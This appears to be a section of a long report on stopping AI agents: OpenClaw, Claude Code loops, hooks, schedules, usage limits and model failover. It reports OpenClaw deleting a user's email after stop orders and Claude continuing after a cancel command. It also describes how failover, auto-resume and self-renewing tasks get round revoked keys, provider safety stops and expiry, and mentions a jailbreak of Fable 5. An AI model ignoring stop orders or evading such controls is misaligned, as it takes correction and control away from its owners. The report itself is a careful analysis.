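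Moving the agent to a laptop would not have fixed the underlying problems, however. The inbox would still have filled the context window, the summary could still have lost the rule, and the stop phrases would have been the same. The computer's ability to run overnight probably didn't matter either, because Yue had given the agent this task and was watching its messages, and a laptop in use would have been awake too. Running overnight would have mattered far more if she had been asleep, since the agent could have continued for hours without anyone noticing.

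The distance also mattered only because Yue had no working remote stop. With a remote login from her phone, she could have killed the process from where she was. Depending on how she had connected the agent to the mailbox, she might also have been able to revoke its access in the phone's browser, but finding the right page under pressure could easily have taken longer than running to the Mac mini.

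### Whether it was user error

Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and wrote that weeks of success with the toy inbox had made her overconfident. Commenters quoted by Tom's Hardware were harsher, particularly given her job. They argued that she should have put the rule in a memory file, which would survive compaction, and should have known that the program recognized a plain "stop". PC Gamer found it odd that she never tried the word on its own and said the story might not be real. The public evidence comes from Yue herself, but the old code explains why each of her messages would have failed.

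Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, argued instead at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona that if someone in charge of AI safety at Meta has this trouble, everyone should be asking how to make sure such systems are hardened and rigorously tested. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that Crawford also criticised companies that avoid responsibility by blaming the algorithm.

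Both sides have a point. Yue let an agent delete email from an inbox that mattered to her, with only a sentence in a chat to hold it back. But "STOP OPENCLAW" is a clear order, and a program that takes orders by chat should act on it. OpenClaw's developers evidently agreed, since they added her wording to the list. Someone watching their email disappear can't reasonably be expected to remember which of several similar phrases works.

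The advice about memory files is only partly right. After the incident, the agent wrote a rule into its memory that it must show a plan and get approval before acting. Such a rule survives if the program reloads the file into the model's context after each compaction. In Chen's tests, rules that arrived as memory entries within the conversation were nearly as vulnerable as rules in ordinary messages, while rules in the system message, which the program preserved, held up. A model can also break a rule that is in its context, as the 13 sessions with a restated rule show.

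A stronger safeguard is for the program to block deletions until the owner approves them. OpenClaw already had a feature in February that could hold shell commands for approval, and the agent was using shell commands to delete Yue's email. Approving every search would soon become tiresome, so the owner would want to let the agent read freely and require approval only for deletions. Yue's agent would then have had to wait for her approval before deleting anything, even if the summary had left out her instruction.

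## Claude Code: loops that block stopping, and schedules that expire

Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent kept working after she told it to stop. Programmers who use coding agents often complain of the opposite. The agent writes half a feature, reports that it has finished and waits for its user, who may be asleep. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has several features that keep it working when it would otherwise stop, and Anthropic has put limits on most of them. It runs in a terminal, a code editor or a desktop app, and some of its work can also run on Anthropic's servers.

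### From a shell loop to an official plugin

The best-known way to keep a coding agent running is the Ralph loop. Geoffrey Huntley, an open-source developer, was frustrated at having to review and re-prompt an agent after every error. According to VentureBeat's *How Ralph Wiggum went from The Simpsons to the biggest name*, he responded with a five-line script, which he named after the dim but persistent schoolboy in *The Simpsons*.

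*A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026) reproduces the central line, which Huntley published in July 2025. It reads a prompt from a file, passes it to a coding agent called Amp, waits for the agent to exit, and repeats this forever. Each round starts a new conversation, and the agent gets information about earlier rounds from the files they changed. Much like a supervisor, the loop starts the next round at once if someone kills the agent, so that person has to end the loop itself, which closing the terminal window normally does.

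Much of the loop's appeal is that it works overnight. VentureBeat quotes Matt Pocock, a developer and educator, describing the dream of waking up "to working code". In LinearB's *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum loop*, Huntley compares the experience to building software while asleep. VentureBeat also reports a 14-hour session that updated an old codebase without human input, and a $50,000 contract that a developer reportedly completed for $297 in model fees. These are successes that users chose to share, so they give little idea of how often a loop left overnight produces something useful.

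Dex had mixed results with loops. One spent six hours tidying a messy web codebase, and the team liked the outcome, but it conflicted with other changes and nobody merged it. Another built a productivity app from specifications that Dex hadn't really read, and the output was poor. Huntley calls it "overbaking" when a loop runs too long and the agent starts adding odd features such as support for post-quantum cryptography. Dex's team now runs such jobs once a night, because one small change is easier to deal with in the morning than fifty.

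In December 2025, Anthropic released the loop as an official plugin, first called ralph-wiggum. Its page, Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, listed 196,527 installs on December 3, 2026. Some users will have tried it once and forgotten it, so the number of loops running could be far smaller. The count still shows that interest in an agent that won't stop early goes well beyond a few enthusiasts.

### How the stop hook works

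The plugin keeps the agent working with a stop hook rather than restarting it from outside. A stop hook is a user-supplied script that Claude Code runs when the agent is about to finish, and it can send the agent back to work. The sequence below follows *Ralph Wiggum*, a copy of the plugin's instructions, and *Debugging a Ghost in the Machine*, a developer's account of the plugin's code.

The user types one command with a task and a completion phrase such as "DONE". The plugin saves the task in a state file in the project's folder. Claude works on the task and ends its turn. Before control returns to the user, Claude Code runs the script. If the state file exists and Claude has not written the completion phrase, the script returns a "block" decision along with the original prompt. Claude Code gives Claude that prompt as its next instruction, and a new round begins. The loop ends when Claude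 writes the phrase or when the number of rounds reaches a limit the user has set.

All of this happens in one conversation. Dex considers that a mistake, because the point of the original loop was to give each piece of work a fresh context window. A long conversation can also trigger compaction, which may have removed Yue's instruction to ask first from her agent's context.

Stop hooks have other uses. The programmer who posted *Tell HN* in April 2026 had written one that blocked Claude from finishing if it had changed code and not run the tests afterwards. Few people would object to an agent that has to run the tests before it can stop. The programmer complained that a new version of Claude routinely ignored the rule, which is possible because a hook can start another round but can't make the model do anything useful in it.

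Users can still interrupt the agent by pressing Esc. According to Anthropic, a stop hook doesn't run after a user interruption, so this should end the turn without starting another round. But the state file remains, so if the user then asks an unrelated question, the script will probably find the file when Claude finishes answering and restart the loop.

### Stops that failed

The plugin has a command for ending the loop, but at least one user found that it didn't work. Aistotle, in *[ralph-wiggum] /cancel-ralph command acknowledged but ignored*, describes sending the command during a loop with a limit of thirty rounds. Claude noted in its reasoning that the command cancels the loop, but then reasoned that it should keep working on tests that hadn't passed yet, and ran more commands. Aistotle had to close Claude Code to stop it.

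This could happen because the command relies on the model to cancel the loop, and no part of the program does so by itself. The command's text, which *Cancel Ralph* preserves, is a set of instructions for the model to look for the state file, note the number of the current round, delete the file and report that the loop is over. Claude therefore received the order to stop as one more piece of text, alongside an unfinished task.

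It is unclear from Aistotle's report whether Claude deleted the file before continuing. If it did, only the current round continued, and the loop would have ended the next time Claude finished. If it didn't, the script would have kept sending Claude back to work. Either way, the model contributed to the failure. Calling this self-preservation would be a stretch, because Claude gave the failing tests as its reason, and fixing them was presumably part of the user's request. This is also a single report, and it doesn't show how often the same thing happened to others.

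Aistotle suggests that the command should set a flag, which the script would check before feeding the prompt back. This would help only if the program set the flag without waiting for the model, and it would help more if the program ended the current turn at the same time.

People who tried to stop the loop without the command ran into other trouble, even with methods a competent programmer might well try first. *[Sprint 4] Ralph Loop has no completion condition*, a maintainers' record from a project built on the web software Drupal, warns against marking the loop as inactive in its state file, because the script never checks that field. Dex found that deleting the state file before stopping the loop broke Claude in the project where the loop was running until the user disabled the whole plugin.

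The loop could also spread to unrelated work. *[ralph-wiggum] Stop hook affects all sessions in project*, a second report by Aistotle, describes a loop running in one panel of a code editor while the user had an ordinary conversation with Claude in another. When Claude finished its answer in that conversation, the hook fed it the loop's prompt, and it began working on the wrong task. A user who wasn't watching closely might not have noticed.

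*Debugging a Ghost in the Machine* traces this to a simple oversight. Claude Code runs a plugin's hooks for every session in a project, and the plugin kept its state in one file with a fixed name. The script checked only whether that file existed, so any session that tried to finish while the file existed joined the loop. The developer's fix puts the session ID in the file's name. A later version of the script keeps sessions separate, according to *深入解析 Claude Code 的 Ralph Loop Stop Hook*, a Chinese-language walkthrough of the code.

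A user of Cursor, a code editor with its own AI agent, complains in the Cursor forum thread */ralph-loop running non-stop* that a Ralph loop carried on after its task was finished. The user killed Cursor, restarted it, closed the conversation and opened a new one, but the loop continued there, using up paid tokens each time.

According to the reply in the thread, Cursor limits an agent to five automatic rounds per conversation, but typing anything in the conversation resets the count, even a message telling the agent to stop. Yue's messages waited in a queue, while this user's attempts to stop the loop may each have given it another five rounds. The reply recommends using the cancel command and then starting a new conversation. Removing the loop permanently also requires editing a settings file, deleting leftover temporary files from a terminal and restarting the editor.

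The loop in that thread was a community plugin, but Cursor's own plugin collection now includes a loop plugin too. Cursor's *Cancel Ralph* (2026) tells the model to delete the loop's folder, so cancelling also depends on the model following that instruction.

### Limits on the number of rounds

The simplest limit on a Ralph loop is the one the user sets when starting it. VentureBeat passes on the advice to always set a maximum, such as 20 or 50 rounds, so that the agent can't spend money indefinitely on an impossible task. According to *Ralph Wiggum*, the official plugin runs an unlimited number of rounds by default, so the VentureBeat article was too generous in describing it, in contrast to Huntley's script, as strictly bound by token limits and safety hooks. When the article appeared in January 2026, Claude Code had no general cap on stop hooks either. If a user forgot to set a maximum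 and the task could never succeed, the loop would have run until it crashed, it hit a usage limit or somebody noticed.

In version 2.1.143 of Claude Code, Anthropic added a general cap on how many times in a row stop hooks can block the agent from finishing. After eight blocks, the turn ends with a warning, whatever the hook returns next. Users can change the number with a setting. The release notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.143*, list the cap as a bug fix, and Matins (2026), a digest of software changes, dates the version to May 16, 2026.

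Mensch's *Cap your AI assistant's retry storms before the gate becomes the problem* explains why this mattered to one company. The company used stop hooks to enforce rules such as finishing a code review, but sometimes a hook had a bug. Claude would do what the hook required, the hook would fail to register it, and the turn could never end. A person at the keyboard would notice and step in, but nobody would notice during an overnight job or when six agents each got stuck on a different hook.

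According to Anthropic, the count toward the cap goes back to zero each time Claude uses a tool. Claude reaches the cap quickly if it keeps answering "I have finished" without using a tool, but never reaches it if it runs one test command in every round. Mensch calls the cap a kill switch and concludes that the agent now always gets to end its turn, which is too strong under the current rule. Some of Mensch's own workarounds for a stuck hook involved updating a file before trying again, and an agent that did that each time would keep resetting the count.

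So the cap stops a stuck agent but not a busy one. That makes sense if the aim is to catch faulty hooks without ending useful work, since an agent editing files and running tests may be making progress. But a Ralph loop that keeps changing code to satisfy a test that can't pass is also busy, and it costs far more per round than one that only repeats itself. The user still needs to limit the number of rounds to stop a loop like that.

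Cursor's cap of five counts every automatic round, including busy ones, so it would catch such a loop. However, the count resets when the user types something. This is usually reasonable, because a user who is typing is probably paying attention and wants the agent to continue, but it is a mistake when the user is trying to stop the agent. Cursor could fix most of this by not resetting the count when the message is a recognised stop phrase, though it would then have the same difficulty as OpenClaw in deciding which phrases to recognise.

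OpenAI did the opposite with Codex, its coding agent. In the first version, stop hooks could block the agent from finishing only once in a row. In March 2026, Eternal (2026), in *[hooks] stop continuation & stop_hook_active mechanics*, removed that restriction, so that hooks could "loop forever if they'd like to". The change also gave each hook script a signal that the agent was already continuing because of a hook, which Claude Code's hooks receive too. A script can use the signal to let the agent stop, but only if its author thought to check for it and the check has no bug.

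Within about two months, OpenAI dropped its limit of one block in a row and Anthropic introduced a limit of eight. A limit of one is too low for many honest uses, since an agent may need several attempts to fix a failing test. A default cap that the user can raise seems better. Careful users can change it with one line in a settings file, and it protects users who never thought about loops.

The May release added both persistence and limits on it. Besides adding the cap, it fixed a bug that had kept Esc from cancelling a scheduled loop while Claude was idle between rounds. It also made background sessions keep more of their settings when they stop and start again, including the option that skips permission checks, so a restart no longer turns those checks back on by accident.

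### A goal that a second model checks

A Ralph loop ends when Claude writes a certain phrase, so it relies on Claude being right that the work is done. Anthropic has since built a similar loop into Claude Code with the command "/goal", which the website Mythos dates to May 12, 2026. Anthropic says the command uses a stop hook. The user states a condition, such as "all tests pass", and each time Claude finishes a turn, a smaller model reads the conversation and judges whether the condition is met. If it is not yet met, Claude gets the reason and starts another turn. The goal ends when the smaller model finds that the condition is met or impossible to meet.

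The smaller model can end the loop by judging the goal "impossible", which a loop that only waits for a set phrase can't do. But the smaller model can't open files or run commands. It relies on what Claude has put into the conversation, so if Claude reports a success that never happened, the goal may end too early. A vague condition can keep the loop running too long. Anthropic suggests adding a limit to the condition, such as "or stop after 20 turns". The smaller model judges that limit from the conversation too, so it is less reliable than a counter in the program.

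To stop, the user types "/goal clear", which is a better design than a cancel command that asks the model to delete a file. Claude Code also accepts "stop", "off", "reset", "none" and "cancel" in place of "clear", so the user has to remember "/goal" but not the exact word that follows it.

Some other ways of stopping work on a goal don't clear it. If Claude goes several turns without using a tool, Claude Code ends the loop and returns control to the user, but the goal stays set and the checks resume after the user's next message. A user who thinks the goal has ended could restart the work by asking a quick question. Closing the session doesn't clear the goal either. If the user reopens the conversation a week later, perhaps just to look something up, Claude Code restores the goal and resets its turn count.

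When background work keeps a goal waiting, Claude Code can start a turn by itself to check on that work. These check-ins originally had no limit while the session was idle, but Anthropic has since capped them at three, after which Claude Code waits for the user to send something.

Codex also has a "/goal" command. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* recommends it for long-running work with a "verifiable stopping condition", including large changes to a codebase and repeated attempts at a deployment. Both companies thus ask the user to define the end before the agent starts. This is good practice, and it works best for tasks with a clear test. A request like "Make the website nicer" has no clear test, so the user has to set a limit on turns or time, or come back and stop the agent.

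An employer can also turn these features off in Claude Code, but a developer's colleague cannot. One setting allows only hooks that the organisation has approved and makes "/goal" unavailable.

### Three kinds of schedule

Loops keep an agent working on one task until the task ends. Schedules start the agent again at set times, much as OpenClaw's heartbeat does. Claude Code has three kinds of schedule, which differ mainly in where they run.

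| | Session task | Desktop task | Cloud task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | In an open Claude Code session | On the user's computer, through the desktop app | On Anthropic's servers, or on the organisation's own |
| What happens when the laptop closes | Nothing runs while the laptop sleeps. | Runs are skipped, and the app makes one catch-up run after the laptop wakes. | The task keeps running. |
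| Who can switch it off | The user, or anyone who can close the session | The user, or anyone who can close the app | The user, or an Owner of the organisation's account |
| When it expires | Seven days after its creation, if it recurs | No set date | No set date |

Users create session tasks with the "/loop" command. They can set an interval, such as every thirty minutes, or let Claude pick a delay of between one minute and one hour after each round. The prompt is also optional. Without one, according to Anthropic, Claude continues unfinished work, looks after the user's current code changes and, if nothing else is waiting, searches for bugs or things to simplify. That work has no natural end, but there is some protection because Claude is allowed to push code or delete things only to continue something the conversation has already authorised.

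Closing the terminal stops a session task unless the user has moved the session to the background. When Claude is idle in a background session, pressing Esc ends a self-paced loop, but pressing Ctrl+C twice only disconnects the user and leaves the loop running. Resuming a closed session restores unexpired recurring tasks but not self-paced loops. Users can disable the scheduler entirely with a setting.

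In November 2026, Anthropic changed what happens when Claude neither schedules the next round of a self-paced loop nor ends it. Claude Code used to schedule one more round about twenty minutes later, in case the omission was a mistake. Now, according to Anthropic's changelog, the loop ends, and users who want the old behaviour have to turn it back on. The new default will sometimes end a loop the user wanted, but the user can restart it in a few seconds. The old default kept the agent running when the user hadn't requested another round and Claude hadn't scheduled one.

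Desktop tasks run only while the computer is awake and the app is open. Anthropic offers a "Keep computer awake" setting that stops the computer from sleeping when idle. Closing a laptop's lid still puts it to sleep, so the simplest physical off-switch still works. When the laptop wakes, the app makes one catch-up run for the most recent time it missed in the previous seven days, so a daily task that missed six days runs only once. The catch-up run can come at an odd hour, so Anthropic advises users to add instructions to the prompt, such as to skip the work if it is past 5 p.m.

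A desktop task may also halt because it needs permission and nobody is there to give it. Anthropic advises users to start a test run, watch for these requests and choose "always allow" for each. This keeps the task from stalling every night, but it also removes a point at which the user would have learned what the agent was about to do. Users can later review and withdraw these permissions on the task's page.

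Cloud tasks don't need the laptop or the app. According to Anthropic, they can run at most once an hour on a schedule, and they can also start when another program calls them or when something happens in a GitHub repository, such as a new proposal to change the code. The user can pause a task with a switch on its web page, from any device with a browser. This is a better remote stop than most OpenClaw owners have. But the switch controls only future runs, so a user who sees the agent doing damage should also open the current run.

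An Owner of a company account can turn off cloud tasks, but only for everyone, which also stops other members' useful tasks. Teammates can't see or manage one another's tasks. The agent's code changes and Slack messages still appear under the name of the person who created the task. If that person is on holiday and the task posts nonsense every hour, a teammate can ask the Owner to switch everything off or limit what the task can reach, for instance by restricting who can change important code branches.

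Cloud tasks stop by themselves in a few situations. If a task loses its connection to GitHub, it skips runs and turns itself off after 72 hours. It also goes on hold while the user's subscription is paused, and stays off afterwards until the user turns it on again. A lapsed subscription is therefore a more durable stop than OpenClaw's ordinary stop command, even though the user who let it lapse may not have been thinking about the agent.

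### A forgotten hourly task

Anthropic says recurring session tasks expire because the time limit "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run." The limit was three days when the feature launched in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic turns Claude Code into a background worker with local scheduled tasks*. It is now seven days. When a task reaches the limit, it runs one last time and then deletes itself.

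Suppose a developer asks Claude to check a website's error log every hour during a difficult launch, then forgets about the task after the launch goes well. The table counts the runs under each rule, assuming that each run costs fifty cents. The session and cloud tasks run around the clock. The desktop task runs on a laptop that is awake for eight hours every day, with one catch-up run each morning.

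| Type of task | Runs after 30 days | Cost after 30 days | Runs after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session task with the old three-day limit | 72 | $36 | 72 |
| Session task with the current seven-day limit | 168 | $84 | 168 |
| Desktop task with no expiry | 270 | $135 | 3,285 |
| Cloud task with no expiry | 720 | $360 | 8,760 |

The numbers for session tasks are close to a maximum, because a task can reach them only if its session stays open the whole time. On the laptop that sleeps for sixteen hours a day, a session task would run about 56 times before it expired. It expires seven days after it is created, even if the laptop was asleep for much of that time.

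Extending the expiry limit from three days to seven raised the possible waste in this example from $36 to $84. It probably also made the feature much more useful, since a task created on a Monday used to expire by Thursday, in the middle of the working week. The extra $48 is small compared with the $4,380 that the forgotten cloud task would cost in a year.

Neither the cap on stop hooks nor a limit on rounds in a Ralph loop would help with any of these tasks, because each run finishes normally and the next one starts on schedule.

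Expiry limits how long a task can keep running, but not how much work it does in that time. A task that runs every minute could start 10,080 times in seven days if each run took less than a minute. A session can also hold up to fifty tasks at once, and fifty hourly tasks would make 8,400 runs in a week, although they would have to wait for one another. Expiry after a week also can't prevent harm the agent does on its first run. The developer's task only reads a log, so harm grows slowly and a week is soon enough, but for an hourly task that deletes old files, a week could be too late.

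### Whether expiry works as an off-switch

Expiry can end a task that everyone has forgotten, whereas sending a stop command or ending the process takes a person who knows the agent is running and can reach it. Expiry also works whether or not the model cooperates, because the scheduler deletes the task without sending Claude a request to stop.

Expiry mainly inconveniences people who still want the task. Someone who relies on an hourly check might discover that it has expired only when the reports stop, the same silence that leads OpenClaw owners to install watchdogs. A short notice a day before the last run, with a button to renew, would solve this and give the user a reason to consider whether the task is still worth having.

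A user can currently renew a task by asking Claude, in one sentence, to cancel it and create it again. Making renewal this easy seems right, because the limit exists to catch forgotten tasks, and someone who renews a task has not forgotten it. If renewal were difficult, more people would look for a way to avoid it permanently.

Users could easily get around the time limit. Anthropic points those who want something more lasting to desktop and cloud tasks. A programmer could also have the computer's own scheduler start Claude Code every hour, and the limit would not apply. An agent might also be able to renew its own task. Claude creates and deletes session tasks with ordinary tools, so a prompt that ended with an instruction to recreate the task every six days would probably keep it going for as long as the session lasted. That one sentence would remove the expiry, and the user could forget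 about the task as before. Letting only a person renew a task would prevent this, and the limit would still be little trouble for an attentive user.

The expiry limit applies to session tasks, which are already the easiest to stop because they usually end when someone closes a terminal or a laptop. Cloud tasks keep running after either is closed and have no set expiry, so a forgotten one can run for years if the subscription and the GitHub connection last that long.

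There are reasons to treat them differently. People create cloud tasks deliberately for jobs such as sorting new bug reports every weeknight, which should not vanish after a week. Cloud tasks also appear in a list with their run history and draw on the user's regular usage allowance, so the user might come across a forgotten one. But a history page helps only if someone opens it. If nobody has looked at a cloud task for three months, the system could message its owner to ask whether to continue, and pause the task if no answer came within a week or two. The hourly task in the example would run a little over 2,000 times before that message was sent, which is a lot of wasted work but less than a quarter of a year's runs.

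## Provider limits and cut-offs, and how users get past them

Even a forgotten cloud task stops doing anything if Anthropic refuses to run the model for it. Most such interruptions come from usage limits, which providers set to control costs and ration computing capacity. A few come from concerns about safety or national security. Users have built ways to keep their agents running after they hit usage limits, and some of these would also work when a provider cuts an agent off for safety reasons.

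### Limits on round-the-clock use

In July 2025, Anthropic told Claude subscribers that it would add a weekly limit to the existing one, which reset every five hours. In the email, which tankenmate (2025) posted as *Anthropic introduces new weekly limits for paid subs*, Anthropic said that some people were breaking the rules by sharing accounts or reselling access. Others were "running Claude 24/7 in the background", which it listed as an advanced use and not as a violation. It said both affected capacity for everyone else. It expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5% of users.

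In posts that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic called the second group's uses "remarkable" and said it wanted to enable them, but that a few were very costly. One customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model.

The email estimated that most subscribers on the smaller Max plan would get 140 to 280 hours a week with Sonnet 4, a mid-sized model, and 15 to 35 hours with the larger Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so a single agent working without a break could run on Sonnet for almost six days or more, but on Opus it would reach the limit on the first or second day and then wait for the rest of the week. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul*, many developers felt that Anthropic was punishing many people for what a few had done.

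From April 4, 2026, Anthropic no longer let subscribers use their plan's allowance through outside tools such as OpenClaw, and they had to pay for that use separately. Anthropic's Boris Cherny said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" (Axios, *The AI agent buffet is closed*, 2026). The Next Web (2026) put the increase in users' costs at up to 50 times. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and had since joined OpenAI, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* reports that Anthropic offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription. An agent whose owner missed the email would presumably still have stopped working on April 4.

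The rule didn't last in that form. In May, Anthropic announced that subscriptions would cover outside tools again from June 15, through a separate monthly credit. Zed, which makes a code editor, listed credits of $20 to $200 depending on the plan and warned that requests would stop when the credit ran out, unless the user had agreed to pay more. On June 15, Anthropic paused the change. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, outside apps still draw on the ordinary subscription limits. Yet Anthropic's rules forbid developers to route requests through a subscriber's plan on their behalf, so an OpenClaw owner could reasonably be unsure what the subscription covers.

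Providers justify their restrictions by how much more an agent uses than a person. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) estimates that a person might send dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can make thousands of requests. A flat monthly price works only if most customers leave much of their allowance unused, and an agent that works all night leaves little. Users can answer that they paid for a stated allowance and that it shouldn't matter whether they are awake when they use it. That is a good argument against banning particular tools when a weekly limit already caps what any tool can use, but a weaker one against the limit itself.

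Limits also send customers to other providers. Axios reports that OpenAI offered new business customers two months of free Codex use just as Anthropic was tightening its rules. In July, Anthropic kept its best model in its more expensive subscriptions, at half the usual limits. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) attributes this to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. People who sign up with a second provider to avoid one company's limits can also move their agent there if the first company refuses to serve it.

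### Waiting for the reset

The simplest response to a usage limit is to wait, and several developers have automated the waiting. pkg.go.dev's *autoclaude* (2026) describes a program that watches several Claude Code sessions and types "continue" in each when its limit resets. *How I Got Claude Code to Resume Itself Overnight* (2026) describes another, which sends Anthropic a tiny request to check whether the limit still applies. If it does, Anthropic refuses the request at no charge and replies with the exact reset time, which the program uses to schedule the agent's restart.

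Automatic resumption turns the five-hour limit from a stop into a pause. Suppose a coding agent misunderstands its task at eleven at night, reaches its limit at midnight and has to wait until three. If it then resumes automatically, its owner may wake at seven to five hours of bad work instead of one. The limit still caps how much the agent can do between resets, but it no longer keeps the agent idle until someone has looked at the work.

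Anthropic (2026) added its own version to the Claude Code desktop app in August. When a session reaches its limit, the user can tick a box to have the app retry the interrupted turn after the reset, provided the session stays open. The notice for the weekly limit doesn't include this box. That seems sensible, since a pause of a few hours rarely changes what the user wants, but the task may be out of date after several days.

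Other users avoid the wait with a second account. OpenClaw can hold several logins for the same provider and switch between them, and its documentation gives the example of an OpenAI subscription with a pay-per-use key as backup. When the subscription reaches its limit, the agent continues on the key, and it can return to the subscription after the reset. This is an ordinary paid arrangement, unlike the account sharing that Anthropic complained about. But the owner no longer has a fixed price, so a loop that would have stopped at the limit can run up a bill all night unless the owner has also capped spending on the key.

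Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people resume their agents automatically or keep spare accounts for them. SourcePulse's *claude-auto-resume* lists 608 stars for one resumption script on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Stars work much like bookmarks, so they show some interest but not how many people run the script. Anthropic's 5% figure is the share of users who would reach the weekly limit and doesn't cover what they did next.

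### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On the evening of June 12, 2026, users could not regain access to Claude Fable 5 by waiting or paying. Anthropic had released it to the public three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and led the company to withdraw both Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and notes that the government never published the order or its legal basis.

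The suspension took effect quickly and across several services. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of the notice on Claude's status page, has a timestamp equivalent to 8:50 p.m. Eastern, about three and a half hours after the order, though access may have ended earlier. Amazon's cloud service revoked both models in every region at Anthropic's request, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), and GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant. Customers could not override these suspensions. All other Claude models stayed available.

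Access came back in stages. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The order had come after Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks this technique in over 99% of cases.

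Anthropic also tried the exploit on other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if it is right, anyone using an agent for that task could have switched models and carried on.

The withdrawal's effect on an agent depended on the agent's setup. An agent that could use only Fable 5 could not run until July 1, but it would then have restarted without its owner doing anything if its schedule was still in place. Cyrus, which sells a coding agent, used Opus 4.8 as the default in the meantime, according to the company's *When is Fable coming back?*. Its customers may have noticed little more than a change in quality. The withdrawal succeeded in taking two models out of use. It would have been a poor way to stop agents, though nobody had ordered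 Anthropic to stop them.

### An agent with three models

Many agent programs can make such a switch automatically. OpenClaw's *Model failover* explains how OpenClaw does it. The owner lists models in order of preference. When a request fails because of a temporary problem or a usage limit, OpenClaw retries the same model, up to ten times for a limit. It then tries any other account the owner has with that provider, and after that the next model on the list. It switches only if it has evidence that repeating the failed attempt is safe, so that a second model doesn't, for example, send an email the first has already sent.

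In this hypothetical example, an agent answers customers' emails for a small shop. Its owner has listed Fable 5 first, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 second, and a Qwen model that runs on a computer in the shop third. The table applies OpenClaw's current rules to the events of June 2026. The date of the OpenAI limit is invented.

| What happens | What the provider's stop achieves | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
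| June 12: Anthropic withdraws Fable 5. | Fable 5 handles no more of the shop's requests. | The agent keeps answering email, now with GPT-5.5. Its schedule, memory and access to the mailbox stay the same. |
| June 17: The shop reaches its weekly limit at OpenAI. | The shop uses no more of OpenAI's capacity until the limit resets. | The agent keeps answering email with the Qwen model. |
| July 1: Anthropic restores Fable 5. | The withdrawal is over. | The agent's next run uses Fable 5 again. |

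Both providers got what they wanted, and the agent kept running. OpenClaw tells the owner in the chat when it switches models, except in group chats, but an owner who is asleep won't read the message until morning. By then, a model the owner chose only as a last resort may have been writing to customers for hours. It has the same access to the mailbox as Fable 5 but probably makes more mistakes. That hardly matters if the job is only to read and summarise, but if the agent sends or deletes things, the owner might be better off listing fewer fallback models and accepting that it will sometimes stop overnight.

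If the shop's computer also failed, OpenClaw would report that no model was available. The gateway and its schedule would still be running, and OpenClaw would try all three models again at the next heartbeat.

Switching also weakens one of the owner's own ways to stop the agent. OpenClaw moves to the next account or model when a key is revoked, so an owner who revokes the Anthropic key to stop the agent may just move the work to GPT-5.5. Cancelling the run works better because it ends the attempts with every model on the list. The owner can also empty the list, or choose one specific model for a conversation, in which case OpenClaw reports a failure instead of switching.

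Owners have good reasons to set up a list anyway. A shop that pays for its agent and has promised customers a reply by morning needs the agent to work even when one provider is down. Claude's status history, as copied by IsDown, shows eleven notices of elevated errors on various models between June 7 and June 12. On June 23, with Fable 5 still unavailable, errors affected several more Claude models at once, according to The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026). An agent that had fallen back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 could have failed a second time that day. OpenClaw Hub's *OpenClaw Model Fallback Chain Guide* therefore advises owners to alternate between providers, and its sample list names models from four companies besides Anthropic.

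### When the refusal is a safety measure

Unlike usage limits, some refusals depend on a judgement about what the agent is doing. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews agents' reasoning and actions for signs that an agent has misread its instructions, for instance before deleting data or transferring sensitive files. If the system finds a problem, it can block the conversation, and the agent's program then receives a distinct error code. OpenAI tells developers not to retry the work automatically and to have a person compare what the agent did with what the user wanted.

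OpenAI can block a conversation only if the program sends its requests in a way that identifies them as parts of the same conversation. Otherwise it can only send an alert. This monitoring doesn't cover requests sent through OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface. The review also runs while the agent keeps working, so the agent may finish a deletion before the block arrives.

OpenClaw's developers have made it respect this block. It stops work in the conversation, holds any waiting messages and doesn't try another model. In some setups the owner can read OpenAI's findings and decide to continue. OpenClaw also ends the turn when a provider gives a final refusal to a request. However, if OpenAI refuses a request on cybersecurity grounds, OpenClaw may retry it once on another OpenAI model, Daybreak Blue, where OpenAI still decides whether to serve it. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request,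 Anthropic makes a similar switch itself and sends the request to Opus 4.8.

But when OpenClaw receives an error it doesn't recognise, it normally moves on to the next model, so a provider's safety stop works only if OpenClaw's developers have prepared for it. If devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* is right, the June withdrawal had no special code, and requests to Fable 5 returned a 404, the standard error for something that doesn't exist. OpenClaw switches when a model is missing, whether the company has retired it or a government has ordered its removal. That did no harm in June, since the order covered two models and customers were free to use the others.

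Switching to another model may solve the problem if the first model is behaving badly, but it could do harm when the fault lies outside the model. If a summary of the conversation has left out an important instruction, as may have happened to Summer Yue's agent, the next model receives the same faulty summary. If her provider had cut off the model at 6:02 with an error that OpenClaw didn't recognise, a second model on her list could have gone on deleting her email.

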